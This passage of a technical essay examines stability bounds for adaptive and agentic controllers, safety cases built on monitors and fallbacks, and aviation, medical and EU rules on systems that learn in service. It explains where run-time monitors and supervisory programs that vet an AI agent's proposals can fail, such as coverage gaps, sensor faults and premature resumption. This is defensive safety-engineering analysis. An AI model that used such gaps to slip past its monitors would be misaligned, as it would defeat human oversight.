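For a large trained policy, the limited correction is the easiest of the three to justify, because its limit holds whatever the adaptive part learns. But the hardest question, how much change the frozen policy can tolerate, still has to be answered by testing.

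### Controllers that choose their own tools and strategies

Besides adjusting weights, some newer designs let an AI agent keep a memory, call outside programs, choose between controllers, rearrange the steps that produce a command or revise the goal. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, treat each of these abilities as a form of adaptation, delay or switching, which are familiar threats to stability.

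Their first theorem extends the dwell-time condition, τ > ln(m)/r, to controllers whose parameters also adapt. The condition becomes

τ > ln(m)/(r − a),

where r and m are again the decay rate and the largest jump of the Lyapunov functions, and a is the largest rate at which adaptation can push them up. In the mass-on-a-spring example, where r is 0.5, an a of 0.25 doubles the required time from 2.8 to 5.5 seconds, and with an a of 0.5 the theorem allows no repeated switching at all. Delay enters in the same way, as a further subtraction from r. A slow call to an outside program therefore leaves less room for switching.

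The theorem assumes, without proving, that the parameters stay in a bounded set and that every controller is stable at every frozen value in that set. The running example, whose gain starts at zero, fails the second assumption. A controller restricted to the gains that are safe to freeze would satisfy it, so the theorem suits agents that refine a working controller better than agents that search for one.

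A further theorem combines all the effects into what Eslami and Yu call a stability budget:

r > adaptation + goal revision + delay + ln(m₁)/τ₁ + ln(m₂)/τ₂.

The last two terms account for switching controllers and rearranging the steps. The idea is sensible, but the theorem's assumptions contradict each other. They require V to be at least some multiple of the squared size of the parameters, and also to fall exponentially while the parameters are frozen. If the parameters are frozen at any value other than zero, V cannot do both. The first theorem's V measures only the plant. If this theorem's V measured only the plant and the agent's memory, the contradiction would disappear and the same proof would give the budget.

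Eslami and Yu propose enforcing the dwell time with hysteresis in a score that the agent computes. If the thresholds are at ±h and the score changes at a rate of at most M, switches are at least 2h/M apart. This bound assumes the score changes continuously. A reply from an outside program or a new instruction from a person could make the score jump past both thresholds at once, so a timer would be safer.

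Apart from the proofs, the only evidence is two simulations, each of a linear plant with two state variables. In the first, a small language model proposed using one of two stabilising controllers when x₁ is above 0.55 and the other when it is below. The paper reports rapid switching and instability, but its printed equations produce only one switch, after about 0.18 time units. After that switch, x₁ never again rises above 0.16 and both variables decay to zero. The difference might arise because the printed tracking controller has no term for its target value.

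In the second simulation, the agent alternated between direct feedback and a longer chain of calculations that included an estimator. The state grew much more when the agent kept each arrangement for eight steps than when it switched at every step. If both arrangements were stable, keeping each one for long enough would be safe, so the result suggests that the longer chain was unstable by itself or needed far more than eight steps to settle. The budget can't protect against an agent choosing an unstable arrangement.

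For an agent too complex to analyse, Eslami and Yu suggest a fixed supervisory program that treats the agent's decisions as proposals and rejects any that change parameters too fast or switch too soon. The program needs values for the rates and factors in the budget, which they acknowledge may be hard to establish when a language model makes the decisions.

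## How does a bound support a safety case for a system that learns in service?

A program that vets parameter changes, such as the one Eslami and Yu suggest for AI agents, protects a machine only if several other things are also true. A safety case sets these out as a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For an adaptive controller with bounded parameters and a fallback, the argument is a chain of six claims:

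1. The plant belongs to the class the designer assumed.
2. The parameters stay within a stated set.
3. Every controller in that set is acceptable for every plant in the class.
4. A monitor detects any departure from these assumptions in time.
5. The fallback controller works from every state in which the monitor can fire.
6. Adaptation resumes only when the plant is back in the assumed class.

A boundedness proof supports only the claim about the parameters. The running example can show what the other claims in the safety case need. In it, the coefficient is between 0.5 and 1.5, the disturbance is at most 0.1, there are two actuator lags of 0.1 seconds, and the safety limit is 1.2. Projection keeps the gain between 2 and 6.

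### The plant and the parameters

Designers support the claim about the plant with physical analysis, tests on the machine and records from similar machines. This evidence describes the machine as it was when they measured it. Suppose the actuator wears until each lag is 0.2 seconds. If the coefficient is 1.5, gains above 4.9 make the loop unstable, but projection still allows gains up to 6, so the claim is false. The plant behaves normally at a gain of 3, and nothing goes wrong until a disturbance raises the gain above 4.9. A regular test of the actuator's response would reveal the wear earlier.

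Projection provides the strongest evidence for the claim about the parameters, because it works even if the plant is outside the assumed class. Engineers need to verify only the few lines of code that compare the gain with its limits, and they can run that code separately from the adaptation law. With leakage, the bound depends on the disturbance and the ideal gain, so a mistake about the plant can invalidate it. Projection can still fail because of a memory error, a starting value outside the set or a limit on the wrong quantity. In the overparameterised example, a limit on the product pq would not have stopped p from growing.

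### Every controller in the set

A bound helps mainly by making verification finite. If the gain must stay between 2 and 6, engineers can test 41 gains spaced 0.1 apart and show that the margins at each one cover the gap to the next. Without the bound, the controller could still reach an untested gain, such as 7. Even with bounds, there can be too many cases to test, since ten parameters with 41 values each give about 13 quadrillion combinations. For a large network, it is more practical to limit how much the network can correct the command, or to adapt a single multiplier, as NASA does on its rocket.

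Testing constant gains also misses the effect of changing the gain during operation. Every constant gain from 1.6 to 14.4 stabilises every plant in this class, but that range fails the circle criterion. The range from 2 to 6 satisfies the criterion for every coefficient from 0.5 to 1.5, so the loop stays stable however fast the gain changes within it. Restricting the gain to this narrower range makes the stability argument independent of the adaptation law.

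If every controller in the set is acceptable for every plant in the class, the designer could choose one of them and never adapt it. In the running example, a fixed gain of 4 keeps the steady offset at or below 0.04. Adaptation then serves only to improve performance, as it does when a fallback covers the whole class.

The claim is false as stated where safety depends on adaptation, as on an aircraft whose control surfaces vary too much in effectiveness for any constant gain. The designer has to show instead that the gain will match the plant quickly enough. A bound cannot show this, because it doesn't determine where in the set the gain will be. The X-15's gain, for example, was within its limits when the aircraft broke up.

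### The monitor and the fallback

ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), is an aviation standard for arguments that rely on a monitor and a fallback. ASTM wrote it with unmanned aircraft in mind and still listed the 2021 edition as active in March 2026. The standard describes run-time assurance, which means supervising an unverified function while it operates instead of proving its design correct beforehand. The standard's architecture closely resembles Simplex but adds a component that checks sensor data before the monitor or the fallback uses them.

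ASTM asks the designer to calculate the operating points at which the protection works. Let F₁, F₂ and so on be the sets of points from which each fallback can keep the aircraft safe, and M₁, M₂ and so on the sets in which each monitor can detect misbehaviour. The system's coverage is

(F₁ ∪ F₂ ∪ …) ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …),

the points where at least one fallback and at least one monitor work. The designer must ensure that the system operates only inside this coverage. The formula doesn't check that the monitor will choose a fallback suited to the particular fault. A separate requirement, for a priority scheme among the available fallbacks, has to deal with that.

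The standard also requires the designer to quantify every delay from the sensor input to the end of the recovery. In the running example with a coefficient of 1 and a command limit of 1, if the actuator was pushing the wrong way at full strength, recovery was possible only from x below 0.65. If the monitor takes 0.2 seconds to detect the problem and switch, x can grow from 0.35 to 0.65 in that time, so the monitor has to fire at 0.35, far below the safety limit of 1.2. Engineers can test such figures by injecting faults into the real machine, but only for the faults they think of.

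A more basic problem is that the fallback may also be unable to handle a plant outside the assumed class. If the coefficient rises from 1.5 to 2.5, with the same command limit and a disturbance of 0.1, the largest x from which any controller can recover falls from 0.6 to 0.36, even without lags. Designers therefore have to verify the fallback for a wider class of plants than they assume for the adaptive controller, and set the monitor's threshold for that wider class.

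None of ASTM's requirements limits the parameters of the unverified function. Collins Aerospace's 2020 presentation *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* argued that a learning component may still contain surprises, but that the architecture around it prevents them from affecting safety. This is true only within the architecture's coverage. If it were always true, the safety case would not need a bound on the parameters. ASTM also advises designers not to use run-time assurance as a substitute for good design of the supervised function.

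An example with invented figures shows what a bound adds to a monitor and fallback. Suppose a controller without a bound endangers the plant once every 1,000 hours, and the monitor and fallback fail in one of every 1,000 dangerous situations. That gives one accident every million hours. If the bound makes dangerous situations ten times rarer, so are accidents. But suppose one in 100 of the original dangerous situations comes from a sensor fault that also defeats the monitor and fallback, and the bound does nothing to prevent these cases. They alone cause an accident every 100,000 hours, so the bound reduces the total accident rate by about 8% instead of 90%.

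### Resuming after a halt

ASTM lets the monitor return control to the unverified function when that function's output is acceptable again. This is weaker than showing that the plant is back in the assumed class, because a fault can remain while the output looks normal. If a loose connector made the sensor fail, the reading may be correct now and wrong again at the next vibration. Better evidence would include a known cause, a test signal that confirms the plant's response, and stored parameters inside their set.

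The standard requires designers to prevent harmful jumps when control is transferred, but only recommends that they prevent frequent switching and keep false alarms acceptably rare. A safety case for an adaptive controller should treat a limit on repeated resumption as a requirement, because repeated resumption can invalidate the case's other claims, as happened with MCAS on the 737 MAX.

### What no parameter bound can cover

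A bound on the parameters does not ensure that the objective is correct. If an operator asks for a pressure deviation of 1.3 in a vessel that bursts at 1.2, a controller with perfect gains will burst it. The reference model can contain a similar mistake, and better adaptation then makes the plant follow the faulty model more closely.

The bound also does not protect against sensor faults. If the sensor in the running example reads 1.1 too high, the controller pushes x to −1.32 or lower at any gain between 2 and 6, even though every parameter stays within its set.

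The bound gives no guarantee for plants outside the assumed class, and can keep the controller from reaching the gain they need. If the actuator lost 90% of its effect, a plant with a coefficient of 1.5 would need a gain above 15, which the limit of 6 rules out. A higher limit would allow that gain, but gains above 14.4 make some plants in the assumed class unstable.

### What regulators allow to change in service

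Aviation regulators mostly assume that the model does not change in flight. In March 2024, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, issued guidance on machine learning that covers only models "frozen" at the time of approval and excludes online learning, meaning learning during operation. The guidance also limits how critical a learned component may be. Aviation grades components from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. EASA said it would initially accept supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, only at level C or below, and unsupervised learning, which has no labels, only at level D.

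In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which it describes as a response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal includes supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), and EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to adapt the framework to individual areas of aviation. 120magl's blog post *Christmas Challenge* lists online learning among the proposal's exclusions, but a blog is weak evidence for the scope of a regulation.

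In June 2026 EASA also published a draft of its next guidance, which adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation, and invited comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). Adding reinforcement learning does not imply that EASA will accept learning in service, because a developer can fully train a reinforcement learning system before approval and then freeze it.

In the United States, the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes "learned" AI, which does not change in operation, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. It explains that nobody can qualify each version of a learning system, so the safety argument has to address the learning process. The FAA treats such systems as a research topic and suggests they may need new regulations, perhaps with active monitoring or recurrent certification. It recommends gaining experience first in low-risk uses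 such as experimental aircraft and small drones.

US medical-device law offers a middle way. Since December 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application. The FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices, final since December 2024, asks for three parts:

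- a description of the planned modifications;
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them;
- an assessment of their benefits and risks.

The guidance covers changes that software makes automatically as well as those people make. Like the projection limits, the description defines in advance what may change. The manufacturer then normally tests each modification under the protocol before releasing it. A controller that changes its gain 100 times a second leaves no time to test each change, so its designer has to verify the whole set of permitted gains beforehand. The MiniMed 670G insulin pump doesn't fit either pattern neatly. It updates its parameters daily, but the update rule was already part of the approved device.

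Similarly, under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, changes to a high-risk system that continues to learn do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and documented them for the initial conformity assessment. A substantial modification requires a new assessment.

Article 15 also requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops in which biased outputs influence the inputs to future operations. An adaptive controller's output always influences its next measurements, by design, so the nearest equivalent to the Act's concern is a controller whose own actions make its data misleading. Least squares with forgetting has this problem when good control leaves the signals almost constant. A test for low excitation would be a reasonable way to address it.

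The Act entered into force in August 2024, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed its duties for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate. For aviation, Article 108 of the Act instead amends the EU's basic aviation regulation, and EASA has to turn the Act's requirements into aviation rules.

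It is doubtful whether the Act covers a controller with one adaptive gain. Its definition of AI mentions adaptiveness after deployment, but also requires a system to infer from its inputs how to generate outputs. A neural network that learns in service fits this definition much more clearly.

### Rules on stopping and restarting

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able, where appropriate, to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. For a plant with no safe off state, such as the running example, the button would therefore have to hand control to a fallback.

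IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes the ways of stopping more precisely, defining three stop categories.

| Category | What happens | Effect on a balancing robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the actuators ends immediately | It falls |
| 1 | The machine stops under control, then power ends | It can lower itself onto a support first |
| 2 | The machine stops under control and keeps its power | It stands still and keeps balancing |

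An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1. Neither is safe for a robot that cannot lower itself, and a stop in which it keeps its balance is only category 2. The EU's Machinery Directive exempts machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, but the manufacturer must then control the hazard another way.

Under the directive, releasing an emergency stop may permit a restart but must not cause one. A machine normally restarts only after a person deliberately starts it, although in automatic mode it may restart by itself if this creates no hazard. These rules concern the machine's motion and do not mention stored parameters, so an operator could follow them exactly and still restart the running example with a gain that had wound up to 20 during the halt.

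The EU's new Machinery Regulation, due to replace the directive on 20 January 2027, comes closer to addressing the problem. It requires that control systems with "self-evolving behaviour" not cause a machine to act beyond its defined task and movement space. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. In effect, these rules require the parameters to stay within a set of acceptable controllers, but the manufacturer still has to show that the set is acceptable.

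### Should only frozen models be allowed in service?

The strongest reason for freezing a model is that engineers then install the same controller they tested, so the evidence describes the system in use. If 500 aircraft adapt separately, they may soon have 500 different controllers, and a fault in one may or may not exist in the others. After an accident, investigators can examine a frozen model directly, but they can reconstruct an adaptive one only if a recorder stored its parameters. NASA's later reconstruction of the X-15 accident depended partly on a record of the controller's gains.

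Under the FAA's approach, a frozen system can still be improved: the manufacturer records data in service, trains a new version and releases it after a fresh safety assessment. The assessment can then catch errors caused by the data before the new version flies. This works well for slow changes such as wear, if assessments are fast enough, but it cannot help with damage during a flight.

A frozen controller also relies on the claim about the plant. The FAA acknowledges that a static model can perform worse when conditions move outside the range its designers considered. EASA (2026), addressing Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, lists declining performance and shifts in the data among problems to look for after deployment. In the running example, ignoring the lags, suppose the coefficient rises to 2.5 when x is 0.2. A gain frozen at 2 lets x pass the limit of 1.2 after 3.6 seconds. An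 adaptive gain that starts at 2 limits the peak of x to 0.54 and settles at about 3.

That comparison is too favorable to adaptation, because a designer could fix the gain at a value other than 2. A fixed gain of 4 handles the change without any growth in x, even with the lags. Adaptation has a safety advantage only if no fixed or scheduled controller covers the plants that may occur, and in that case the designer also loses the simple argument that every controller in the set is acceptable. Supporters of adaptation should therefore have to show that a good fixed controller fails. The simulation of a replacement for the X-15's controller did not show this.

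The distinction between frozen and learning systems is also less clear than the rules suggest. An ordinary PI controller stores a number that changes with every measurement and compensates for an unknown disturbance, but engineers don't usually call this online learning. The gain in the running example is also one stored number that changes by a fixed rule, and engineers can analyse the rule and the plant together. Given the same starting values and measurements, the controller always produces the same command. A ban on every parameter that changes in service would exclude controllers that are easier to verify than many frozen neural networks.

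A better criterion is whether the safety case covers everything the system can become. A controller that adapts one gain within verified limits can meet it. So can a frozen policy with a small, bounded correction, provided the policy tolerates the worst correction on every plant in the class. A large network that rewrites its own weights in flight cannot meet it with present methods, so regulators are justified in preferring frozen models to such systems. The designer of a frozen model still has to monitor the plant and provide a fallback, because freezing the model replaces only the safety case's claim about the parameters.
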